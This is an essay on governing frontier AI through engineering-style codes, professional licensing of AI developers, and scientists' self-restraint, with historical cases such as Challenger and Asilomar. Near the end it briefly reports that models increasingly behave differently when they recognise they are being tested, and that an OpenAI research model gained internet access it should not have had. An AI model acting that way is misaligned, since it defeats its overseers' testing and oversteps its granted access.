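ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023. Their members are national standards bodies, which nominated the experts who drafted it in a joint committee. Many of these experts came from technology companies. The standard requires a company to have a policy for managing AI, assign responsibilities, assess risks and review its own performance. An independent auditor can certify that the company meets these requirements, and Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified. The standard sets no limit on what a model may do, so a certified company can still release a dangerous model.

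The European Union has come closest to repeating what American states did with the boiler code. Its AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants, but leaves the technical detail to European standards. Once the European Commission accepts a standard and publishes a reference to it, the law presumes that a company following it has met the duties it covers. A joint committee of two European standards organisations, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, is writing the standards. National standards bodies send delegations and hold the votes, while trade unions and consumer groups may take part without voting. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business lobbying, reported in January 2025 that more than half of the committee's members came from companies or consultancies.

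In May 2023 the Commission asked for the standards by April 2025. The committee missed that date, partly because it had to reach consensus among many countries on protecting fundamental rights, a subject that product standards had rarely covered. In October 2025 its parent organisations approved shortcuts, such as skipping a final vote on drafts that had already won enough support. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone most of them to December 2027, and those for AI in products such as machinery to August 2028. The boiler committee took about four years to write its 114 pages, and it had a formula to start from.

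The EU used a different method for general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. They included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. About 1,000 participants commented on the drafts, among them AI developers, academics, copyright holders and campaign groups. Developers also had separate workshops with the chairs, and some campaigners criticised this as privileged access. The code came out in July 2025, about two months late.

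The code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all signatories. The chapter on safety and security applies only to developers of the most capable models. These developers must assess four dangers: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They must also report on each model to the Commission's AI Office and, with some exceptions, let outside evaluators test it.

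| Code | Who drafted it | Force in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7000 series | Volunteers, mostly engineers | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Experts from national standards bodies | Voluntary, though customers may ask for a certificate |
| JTC 21's standards | National delegations, with many company experts | Voluntary; the duties they support are mostly postponed |
| EU Code of Practice | Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, after consultation | Voluntary; the duties it supports are law |

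Signing the Code is optional, but it gives a company an accepted way to show that it complies with the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. A company that doesn't sign must prove compliance by other means. The duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

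About two dozen companies had signed the Code when the duties began, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer signed. Most leading Western developers therefore supported the Code from the start, but it was also backed by an authority that could impose fines, which the first edition of ASME's code lacked until states adopted it.

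### A code with no factor of safety

ASME's first boiler code set a safety factor of 5 for new boilers, and later editions lowered the number but did not let manufacturers choose their own. The EU Code, by contrast, tells a developer to define its own risk levels, explain why it considers them acceptable, and keep each model within them. Burri found the same approach in the 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which required companies to reduce risks to an acceptable level but largely let them judge what was acceptable. He expected that courts might not always agree with their judgment after someone had been harmed.

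Engineering codes record lessons from failures. ASME's boiler code grew from 114 pages to more than 16,000 by 2001 as the society's committees added materials, methods and nuclear components. Advanced AI has not yet caused an epidemic or escaped human control, so committees have no such disaster to investigate. Developers also replace models so quickly that a lesson from one may not apply to the next. Engineers do not yet have a formula for calculating the probability of disaster from a model's size, training data and test scores.

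A code with hard numbers would need updating. The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Anyone can check that number, much as an inspector checks a boiler's plates, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so the threshold will miss a growing number of capable models unless the Commission updates it. Vaguer rules last longer because they rely on terms such as "state of the art". But each vague term needs interpreting, and the Hydrolevel case shows what can happen when people with a stake in the answer do that in private. If the AI Office asked a few experts whether one developer's testing method was still state of the art, and two of them worked for a rival developer, the office would need to publish the question, the answer and the experts' names.

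South Carolina's boiler act partly solves the problem of new designs by letting the state permit a boiler that departs from the rules if the applicant proves that it is equally safe. An AI code could do the same, and the EU Code already accepts equally effective alternative methods. But equal safety would be harder to prove for AI, because officials can compare two boilers by the pressure at which each would burst and have no comparable measure for two models.

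Nuclear power is the strongest counterexample to the claim that codes must follow disasters. ASME published its code for nuclear vessels in 1963, when the commercial industry was only a few years old, without waiting for a reactor vessel to burst. It could borrow from the boiler rules because a reactor vessel is also a steel container under pressure. Engineers can borrow in the same way for some of AI safety. They already know how to protect a valuable file from thieves, log what a system does, limit its access to other computers and rehearse a shutdown, so a code could set firm requirements for these now. They have much less to borrow for judging whether a model will deceive its developers or how much it would help an amateur make a pathogen.

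Reports of smaller failures could gradually fill that gap. The EU Code requires signatories to report serious incidents to the AI Office, within two days if a model has badly disrupted critical infrastructure and within five for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model. South Carolina's reformers had no such record to show their legislature. But the reports can improve the next edition of a code only if the people who write it see them, and developers will want to keep many of the details secret.

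## Licensing engineers, and the proposal to license AI developers

AI models have no factor of safety that an inspector could check, so some reformers would rather regulate the people who build them. These reformers propose a licence modelled on the professional engineer's, which makes a named person responsible for a design.

### What an engineer's seal does

In March 1937 gas from a faulty connection exploded at a school in New London, Texas, killing nearly 300 people, according to the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors. Many people blamed poor engineering, according to SNAC's *Texas. Board of Professional Engineers*, an archival record, and that year the legislature banned anyone without a licence from practising as an engineer. Forty states already licensed some or all engineers, according to ASCE Texas Section's *Catalysts for Regulation and Licensure in Engineering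 in the United States*.

*The Texas Engineering Practice Act*, part of the Texas Occupations Code, now requires licence applicants to have a suitable degree, pass the board's examinations and complete at least four years of engineering work. Practising without a licence or an exemption is a crime.

Every licensed engineer has a seal with their name on it. Under the Texas Administrative Code's *Sealing Procedures*, engineers may seal only work that they did or directly supervised, and they take "full professional responsibility" for it. The seal has force because officials who enforce engineering laws may accept only plans that carry one, and because, apart from small jobs, the state and its cities can't build public works that affect safety unless an engineer prepares the plans. If an engineer refuses to seal a plan, the builder has to find another engineer willing to risk their licence by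 sealing it.

The seal also makes it harder for engineers to shift blame. In July 1981 two suspended walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City fell and killed 114 people. The steel fabricator had proposed hanging the lower walkway from the upper one, which doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections, and the engineers approved the change without recalculating. The engineer in charge argued that each engineer answered only for their own part of the work. As Sharma recounts, a committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers rejected this and held the engineer who sealed the final design responsible for the whole structure. Missouri revoked two engineers' licences.

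Engineers without the final say have a weaker duty. The Texas Administrative Code's *Engineers Shall Protect the Public* requires them to warn the people involved about a danger and, if the risk remains, to report any misconduct to the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors or the authorities. In 2024 an engineer asked whether the board could discipline someone whose employer, a public body, had ignored safety concerns about its water system. The board's *Formal Response to Request for Policy Advisory Opinion* (2024) explains that an engineer who can prove they raised the concerns in writing has met the duty, but that sealing a dangerous plan would be misconduct. The board added that it had no authority over the water system's owner, so it can't make an employer listen to an engineer who objects.

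Many engineers never need a seal. In 1965 the Texas legislature exempted employees of private industry, mainly because industry found the licence too restrictive. The current exemption covers staff who design or make their company's own products, which include software according to the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Texas Engineering and Land Surveying Practice Acts and Rules* (2026). Since 2003 the law has also exempted companies that supply NASA with spacecraft.

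### Challenger: engineers overruled

The best-known case of managers overruling engineers is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its seven astronauts. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a solid rocket booster built by Morton Thiokol, a NASA supplier. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints, and in the cold they were slower to spring back and close a gap. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, had warned his managers in a July 1985 memo that a joint failure could kill people.

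On the evening before the Challenger launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to launch below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier flight. NASA's booster managers challenged the advice. During a break that Thiokol requested, a senior executive told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund then supported the launch. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the new recommendation, so a vice president in Utah signed it. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position to accommodate a major customer. It also found that the NASA officials who made the final decision never heard about the engineers' advice.

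The managers had grounds to question the engineers' warning, since gas had also leaked past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F and the engineers admitted that they couldn't prove the cold was to blame. Diane Vaughan's history *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) argues that NASA had gradually come to accept O-ring damage as normal, and that its managers broke no rules that night. The engineers' case was stronger than they made it look, because they had concentrated on the flights with damaged rings. In 1989 the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley included the undamaged flights, all launched at 66°F or above, and estimated that the risk of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F had been at least 13%.

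Licensing the engineers under Texas's rules would probably not have saved the crew. Boisjoly had already warned his employer in writing, which is what the Texas board asks of an engineer without the final say. The Texas Administrative Code's *Engineers Shall Be Objective and Truthful* also requires engineers to tell affected parties what may happen if someone overrules them. That might have brought the warning to NASA's top officials, or even to the astronauts. A law requiring a licensed engineer's seal would have done more. McDonald's refusal to sign had little effect because another executive could sign instead, but under such a law the company would have needed a licensed engineer willing to risk their licence.

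McDonald and Boisjoly told the commission what had happened, and Thiokol took responsibilities away from both. McDonald got his position back after members of Congress intervened, and he led the redesign of the joint. Boisjoly left the company.

### The software exam that few people took

In June 1998 the Texas board voted to recognise software engineering as a licensed discipline, according to *Texas Licensing of Software Engineers*. Texas was the first state to do so. John Speed of the Texas board explained in *What Do You Mean I Can't Call Myself a Software Engineer?* that only licensed engineers could offer engineering services or use an engineering title without restriction.

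The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a leading society of computer scientists, had been working with the IEEE Computer Society to define what a software engineer should know, a definition that a licensing exam would need. ACM's council came out against licensing in 1999, and ACM left the joint project in 2000 because the project had become too closely tied to licensing. ACM argued that knowledge of how to make software reliable was too immature, so a licence would give the public false assurance. It also argued that the engineering licence had grown up around civil engineering and would shut out many of the best software engineers. Candidates at the time could face exam questions on physics and materials that had little to do with programming.

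Supporters of licensing could answer the second objection by writing a better exam. From 2007 a group that included the Texas board, two IEEE bodies and the National Society of Professional Engineers campaigned for one. Ten state boards wrote letters of support, according to C+S Engineer. NCEES, the council that sets engineering exams for state boards, began offering the exam in 2013.

The software engineering PE exam attracted 81 candidates in its first five annual sittings, although the United States had more than a million software developers. NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) reports that 15 people took it for the first time in April 2017, compared with 317 for chemical engineering and 37 for agricultural and biological engineering. NCEES rules require a review when an exam has fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings. After the review, NCEES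 decided to end the exam after the April 2019 sitting. Its director of exams said few software graduates were taking even the introductory engineering exam, and that it was hard to attract candidates when state boards weren't regulating the field.

Hardly anyone needed the licence, because developers at software companies were exempt and few customers asked for a program sealed by a licensed engineer. Its failure therefore doesn't show whether licensed developers write safer software. It suggests that a voluntary licence for AI developers would also attract few people unless a law, an insurer or a large buyer demanded it.

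Texas's exemption for company products doesn't stop the state's engineering board from requiring a licensed engineer to design and seal certain products when public safety makes this necessary. In principle the board could try this with an AI system, though a developer in another state would probably challenge it in court. Licensed engineers can also ask for a seal when they build someone else's product into a public facility. For example, an engineer designing a water plant could refuse to use an AI control system if no licensed engineer would seal its specifications.

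### Sharma's licence for AI engineers

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, wants Congress to require AI engineers to hold a licence. She made the case briefly in *Setting a Higher Bar* (2023) and set out the full plan in "AI's Hippocratic Oath" (2025). Her opening example is the hundreds of AI tools that developers produced to diagnose or manage COVID-19. A review of 731 of these tools found only five that predicted adequately in studies with a low risk of bias. Some tools had reached hospitals within four weeks of the start of development. She thinks engineers would have hesitated to sell them if they could have lost their livelihoods.

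Her plan has four main parts:

- **Schooling.** AI degrees would include compulsory courses in safety, security and ethics, which few of them have today.
- **A licence.** Anyone building commercial AI products would need one, while academic research and open-source work would be exempt.
- **A board.** A federal body of engineers and members of the public would define the work that needs a licence, set standards, investigate complaints and suspend or revoke licences.
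- **Malpractice.** People harmed by an AI product could sue the engineers responsible, who couldn't escape through a contract. Courts would judge the engineers by their profession's customary standard of care.

As in the Hyatt walkway case, whoever gave final approval would be responsible for the whole product, including the choice of training data and the safety testing. Sharma expects employers to pay for malpractice insurance, and therefore to avoid giving orders that could lead to a lawsuit.

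The customary standard is the weakest part of the plan. Sharma likes it because it stops juries from second-guessing experts and protects engineers who hold a respectable minority view. But it also protects a profession whose usual practice is careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court found tugboat owners at fault for having no working radios to receive storm warnings, even though few tugs had them. The court could do this only because ordinary negligence law lets it find that a whole industry has been too slow to adopt a precaution. Only a few companies build frontier AI, so if they all did too little testing, an engineer could follow custom and still release a dangerous model.

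The exemption for research is also hard to apply to frontier AI. Researchers at the leading companies train the models that later become products, and a company can use a powerful model internally for months without selling it. Sharma wants the profession to be able to forbid the open release of highly capable models, but the exemption for open-source work could let some of those releases through. A better boundary would depend on what the model can do, regardless of who trains it or whether it is for sale.

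Sharma acknowledges that professions use licences to protect themselves. American states require cosmetologists to have about ten times as many days of training, on average, as emergency medical technicians. She warns that professions can lower their own standards, fail to punish members, and keep competitors out. To counter this, she proposes a well-funded board with equal numbers of practising and non-practising engineers, public disciplinary hearings, and enforcement by an agency such as the Federal Trade Commission. Antitrust law, which already limits state medical boards, would be a further check.

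These measures would probably prevent the worst abuses that critics found in medicine. They deal less well with a problem particular to AI, which is that most practising experts on frontier models work for the few companies the rules would restrain. Retired engineers and academics could fill some seats, but without access to current models their knowledge would soon be out of date.

### Mittelstadt's four differences in 2026

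In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt argued that AI might not be able to copy medicine because AI development lacked four things that make medical ethics work: common aims and duties to a client, a professional history, proven methods for putting principles into practice, and legal and professional accountability.

His point about aims still holds. Physicians put the patient first, but an AI developer has no equivalent of a patient. Users, buyers and people affected by a product may want different things. Anthropic and OpenAI are now public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a public purpose. But in Delaware, where both companies are registered, only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty.

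AI also still lacks a professional history, although it has more norms than in 2019. Mittelstadt pointed out that some of medicine's most important rules were written after scandals, including the Nuremberg Code after Nazi experiments on prisoners. AI developers now publish safety frameworks and test reports, but they have no long tradition to guide a new employee on when to refuse an order. Their shared commitments have mostly been open letters and company policies.

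Mittelstadt's objection about methods has weakened most in routine safety work. Developers know how to write a policy, train a model to follow it and measure how often it complies. OpenAI did this for conversations about suicide, but the clinicians reviewing the replies often disagreed about which were acceptable. Developers also test models for dangerous abilities, but they have no proven way to show that a model will behave well in use.

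Accountability has changed more, though mainly for companies. New York, California and the European Union can now fine an AI company, or will soon be able to, but an engineer who hides a bad test result has no licence to lose. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis which found that merely having an ethics code has no detectable effect, but that codes work when organisations enforce them and build them into their culture. A licensing board could do some of the enforcing, but employers would still have to build the culture.

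Mittelstadt nevertheless supports licences for developers of high-risk systems, starting with uses such as police facial recognition. He thinks it odd that society licenses professionals but not the people who build systems to replace them. He also warns that employers constrain their developers, so rules for individuals can't replace rules for companies. The Challenger disaster supports this last point.

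He also noted that large teams build AI systems and that often no single person understands the whole. This difficulty has grown since 2019 because AI now does much of the work. Decrypt reported in "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet..." (October 2026) that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, and that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The remaining 12% or so would be hard to seal under a rule like Texas's, which limits engineers to work that they did or directly supervised. An engineer can honestly certify that the team ran specified tests and reported the results accurately, but could only guess that nothing in the model is dangerous.

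### An engineer who refuses to approve a release

Suppose an engineer leads safety testing at a large AI company in California. The company's published framework promises extra safeguards for any model that could substantially help an amateur make a biological weapon. Her tests suggest that a new model could give that help. Her managers think the tests exaggerate the danger and ask her to approve the release by Friday without the safeguards, but she refuses.

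Today the company can usually ask a colleague to approve it, because no law requires her signature. California's SB 53 gives her some protection if she reports her concern. Since January 2026, it has barred frontier developers from punishing employees who assess or manage critical safety risks for reporting certain dangers to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. She needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

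She has a good chance of qualifying, because safety testing is her job and SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework. An older California law also protects employees who refuse to take part in breaking the law. If the company fired her, she would have to show that her report contributed to the decision. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway.

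SB 53 doesn't protect contractors, most staff outside safety work, or anyone who goes to the press. It also wouldn't protect her report if she feared only a smaller harm, such as a chatbot that feeds users' delusions, and the company had followed its framework. Most importantly, it protects her job but doesn't let her veto the model's release, so the model could be in public use long before she won in court.

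A licence like Sharma's would make a qualified person's approval a legal requirement. Her managers would have to persuade another licensed engineer to take responsibility for the release, and that engineer could be sued or lose their licence if the tests had been sound. She could take her licence to another employer. If the board copied Texas's rules, she would also have a duty to warn the company in writing and report any misconduct, and that duty would be easier to defend to an employer than a personal objection.

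Her managers might still find someone else to sign. Suppose 20 licensed engineers at the company know the project well enough to sign, and each has an independent 10% chance of agreeing. The chance that at least one would sign is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. In California's executions, refusal worked because the state couldn't find a willing professional in time. The board could make it harder for managers to keep asking until someone agrees by requiring companies to record every refusal and requiring the next engineer to answer the objections in writing before signing.

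A licence would help most if managers wanted an engineer to skip a required test or alter a result, because few engineers would risk their careers to do that. It would help least if the tests were sound but the results were ambiguous, because another engineer could honestly decide that the danger was acceptable, and a board applying customary standards would have little reason to punish that engineer.

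## Scientists who limit their own research, and AI researchers

A manager who can't get one engineer to approve a release can ask another, unless everyone able to do the work has agreed to hold off. Scientists have sought such agreements on recombinant DNA, the hydrogen bomb and gene-edited babies, with very different results. AI researchers have been seeking one since 2023.

### Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from one organism to DNA from another. They usually copied this "recombinant" DNA inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut and can pass genes to germs that cause disease. In July 1974 eleven scientists led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking colleagues everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria a new resistance to antibiotics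 or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, some of which cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting. They acknowledged acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

The signatories were giving up their own experiments. They included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had recently developed the main method for copying recombinant DNA. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed".

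In February 1975 about 150 scientists and a few lawyers met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide whether to end it. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, reported that most experiments could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. There were four levels, each adding to the one before:

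- **Minimal risk:** lab coats, no eating or smoking, and prompt disinfection.
- **Low risk:** no drawing up liquids by mouth, and safety cabinets for work that could produce airborne droplets.
- **Moderate risk:** gloves, air pressure that keeps air flowing into the laboratory, and bacteria that multiply poorly outside it.
- **High risk:** airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of waste and exhaust air, and bacteria that tests had shown to be confined to the laboratory.

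A few experiments remained off limits, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous germs. Berg and colleagues also acknowledged that molecular biologists did not generally study how bacteria survive outside the lab, so they needed help from specialists in infection and ecology.

NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976, modeled on Asilomar's, according to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*. Scientists who broke the norm could now lose their NIH grants. In 1980 Martin Cline, a blood specialist in Los Angeles, put recombinant genes into two patients abroad without his university's approval. He lost several federal grants and his post as head of his division. Companies that took no federal money didn't have to follow the guidelines, though most promised to. Congress considered extending the rules to them in 1977 but passed nothing.

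Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists had been making public policy in private. They had also concentrated on laboratory accidents and left biological weapons off the agenda. The danger turned out to be much smaller than they had feared, so NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978. The absence of an epidemic is therefore weak evidence that the precautions worked, but the case is much better evidence that scientists will obey rules they set themselves.

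### The hydrogen bomb

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, years earlier than most American officials expected. The physicist Edward Teller and others urged a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. The US Atomic Energy Commission consulted its General Advisory Committee, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory during the war.

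All eight members at the October meeting advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Nobody had a workable design, and the effort would take reactor capacity away from ordinary atomic bombs. But they still gave the programme a better than even chance of success within five years, so they relied heavily on moral objections. Six of them warned that the hydrogen bomb might become "a weapon of genocide". Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted to invite other countries to pledge not to develop it, and argued that the United States could probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

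The commission agreed with its advisers by three votes to two, but the military and influential members of Congress disagreed. On 31 January 1950 President Truman announced that the work would continue. According to an official who attended the final meeting, Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, was told they could, and said that in that case the United States had no choice.

The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested one of comparable design three years later. The weapons scientist Herbert York argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could safely have waited, because its atomic bombs would have deterred the Soviet Union in the meantime. He may be right, but American restraint alone would probably not have prevented the weapon, because Soviet physicists had begun work on it before Truman decided to pursue it.

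Oppenheimer's committee could only advise, because the government owned the laboratories and could find other physicists. Even Hans Bethe, who publicly opposed the bomb in early 1950, joined the work after the Korean War began. In 1954 the commission revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance after a hearing at which officials held his opposition to the bomb against him.

### Gene-edited babies

David Baltimore, a signatory of the 1974 letter, chaired the organising committee of an international summit on human gene editing in Washington in December 2015. The organisers concluded that it would be irresponsible to create babies from edited embryos until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was broad consensus in society, but they could not enforce this.

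In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. The father had the virus, but clinics could already safely prevent him from passing it on. He Jiankui had told several American scientists about his plans. Some objected privately, but none made the plans public. Baltimore called the affair a failure of self-regulation by scientists.

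The Chinese state imposed most of the penalties on He Jiankui. His university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000) for practising medicine illegally. The court used a law on medical practice because China's 2003 ban on implanting edited embryos carried no criminal penalty. Legislators made such implantation a crime in 2021. In the United States, since late 2015, Congress has barred the FDA from reviewing any trial that would involve edited embryos.

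The 2015 statement probably had some influence, since scientists condemned the experiment almost unanimously and most researchers with the skill to repeat it have not. But one person still violated the statement, and his colleagues either found out too late to stop him or kept quiet.

### Control, penalties and rivals

| Case | Who controlled the work | Penalty for ignoring the scientists | What a rival could gain |
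|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | The biologists themselves | Loss of federal grants, from 1976 | Credit for a discovery |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | The US government | None | A far more powerful weapon |
| Gene-edited babies, 2015–18 | Any laboratory with embryos and basic equipment | None at first, later prison in China | Fame |
| Frontier AI, 2026 | A few companies | None | Revenue and, governments fear, military power |

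Self-restraint worked best for recombinant DNA, where the scientists controlled the work, their main funder could punish them and a rival had little to gain. The biologists' pause lasted only seven months, which made it easier to join. Three cases can't show how much each condition matters, but the hydrogen bomb suggests fear of a rival can outweigh almost any argument from scientists. He Jiankui's experiment suggests low stakes aren't enough if one scientist can defect in secret.

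Frontier AI research most resembles work on the hydrogen bomb, because the researchers use computers their employers own. Unlike NIH, the companies and investors that fund AI research profit from speed. Public agencies can set conditions for academics, but academics don't train the largest models.

AI researchers acting together have more power than Oppenheimer's committee did, because few people can build a frontier model. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after its board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, and he was reinstated within days. No group of researchers has yet used this power to delay a model.

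### What AI researchers have asked for

In a March 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed. No major laboratory paused, and one signatory, Elon Musk, announced his own AI company four months later. Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind could all sign the May 2023 statement on extinction because it contained no specific demands. The founders of Physicians for AI Safety later adapted that statement.

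In October 2025 the institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that such AI could be safe and controllable, and strong public support for developing it. Yoshua Bengio signed the statement, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI, and many public figures from outside the field. Its conditions closely resemble those of the 2015 gene-editing summit, and it has the same weakness, because the signatories can't punish a company that ignores it.

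Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, whose second edition appeared in February 2026 with contributions from more than 100 experts. The report summarises evidence but recommends no policies, which makes it easier for experts who disagree about policy to work on it together. It found that models increasingly behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. The report is the closest thing in AI to the shared account of causes that Haas's expert networks gave to governments. However, it sets no norm for releasing a model, and governments can ignore it.

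In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research could accelerate progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of progress. News reports overstated this request. ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that staff had urged the government to slow development, but the signatories had asked for the means to slow it if necessary.

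The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Unlike the 1974 signatories, who postponed their own experiments, the employees of 2026 promised nothing about their own work. They explained that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

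The warnings grew sharper in the autumn. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quoted the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Later in September, Hinton, Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic published a paper warning that automating AI research could set off an "intelligence explosion", a runaway increase in AI's abilities. They urged governments to act, Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close*.

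President Trump had already rejected a slowdown that month, telling reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). His reasoning was close to Truman's.

### How much their judgement is worth

AI researchers have the first of the four supports, knowledge. They understand better than anyone else how developers train models and what those models can do. But like the molecular biologists at Asilomar, they know less about what happens outside the laboratory. For example, they need microbiologists' knowledge to judge whether a model's advice would help an amateur grow a pathogen.

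AI researchers also disagree widely. The best-known survey, from 2023, covered 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Half of them put the chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad at 5% or less, while more than a third put it at 10% or more. Their forecasts also depended on how the question was worded. They gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but an even chance that machines could take over every occupation only by 2116. The two events are nearly the same, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents didn't have a settled view.

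Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that this survey might be biased towards alarm. Only about 15% of the researchers invited took part, and worried researchers may have been more likely to answer. The survey could also understate concern if the most worried researchers had left the field.

Smaller studies also point to divisions among AI researchers. Bao (2022), in *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, found that US-based AI scientists fell into several distinct groups in their views of AI's effects on society. Overall, they saw about as much risk in AI as the public did, but more benefit. In a survey reported by Tech Brew (2025), people in the AI industry were somewhat more supportive than the British public of letting companies train models on any publicly available data, while academics sided with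 the public. The researchers who ran the survey thought a few powerful people were drowning out the field's range of views.

Opinion may be moving towards caution. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. But wanting the field to slow down is easier than slowing down one's own laboratory, and researchers who agree on the aim may disagree about the means. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes surveying American and Chinese experts on the risks and the best remedies, and predicts many contradictory answers with no clear majority. The Future of Life Institute condemned Anthropic in November for racing towards AI that can build itself, and introduced its case with "Experts agree" (*Leading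 figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement*, 2026). Many do, but the surveys don't show agreement across the field.

AI researchers have predicted progress better than their critics tend to assume. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it" (October 2026). Superforecasters, who have excellent records on general questions, missed by the most, as did the public. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and company leaders expected slightly too much. Even Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted that models would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026. They had reached 94% by September.

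This record is a good reason to listen to AI experts on how fast the technology is moving. It also weakens the objection that warnings about speed are mostly hype, since the experts' usual mistake was to expect slower progress. It is much weaker evidence that they can predict catastrophe. A researcher can be right about next year's test scores and wrong about whether a model will escape control, and there have been too few serious failures to score anyone's forecasts of them.

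### Those who know most also gain most

AI researchers are weakest on independence and accountability. They have no disciplinary board, and many of the people who know the newest models best own shares in the companies that sell them. The public seems to suspect this, since it rates AI scientists much higher for competence than for trustworthiness.

Anyone who discounts insiders' reassurances for this reason should be just as careful with their warnings. A warning that a product could transform the world can also advertise it, and rules that slow everyone down can protect the leader. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower gains in capability and acknowledged that his support for regulation had led to accusations of hype and "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the industry. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that Anthropic was winning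 the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell its shares to the public. He granted that Amodei's concern might be genuine but argued that the industry should not police itself.

The argument for listening to insiders anyway is that outsiders often can't see the problem. In September, outside scientists couldn't have known that an OpenAI research model had gained internet access it should not have had unless someone at the company told them. Company leaders also did reasonably well in Todd's scoring, even though they have the most to gain from optimism. Excluding everyone with an interest would leave a panel of people who have never worked with the models they are judging.

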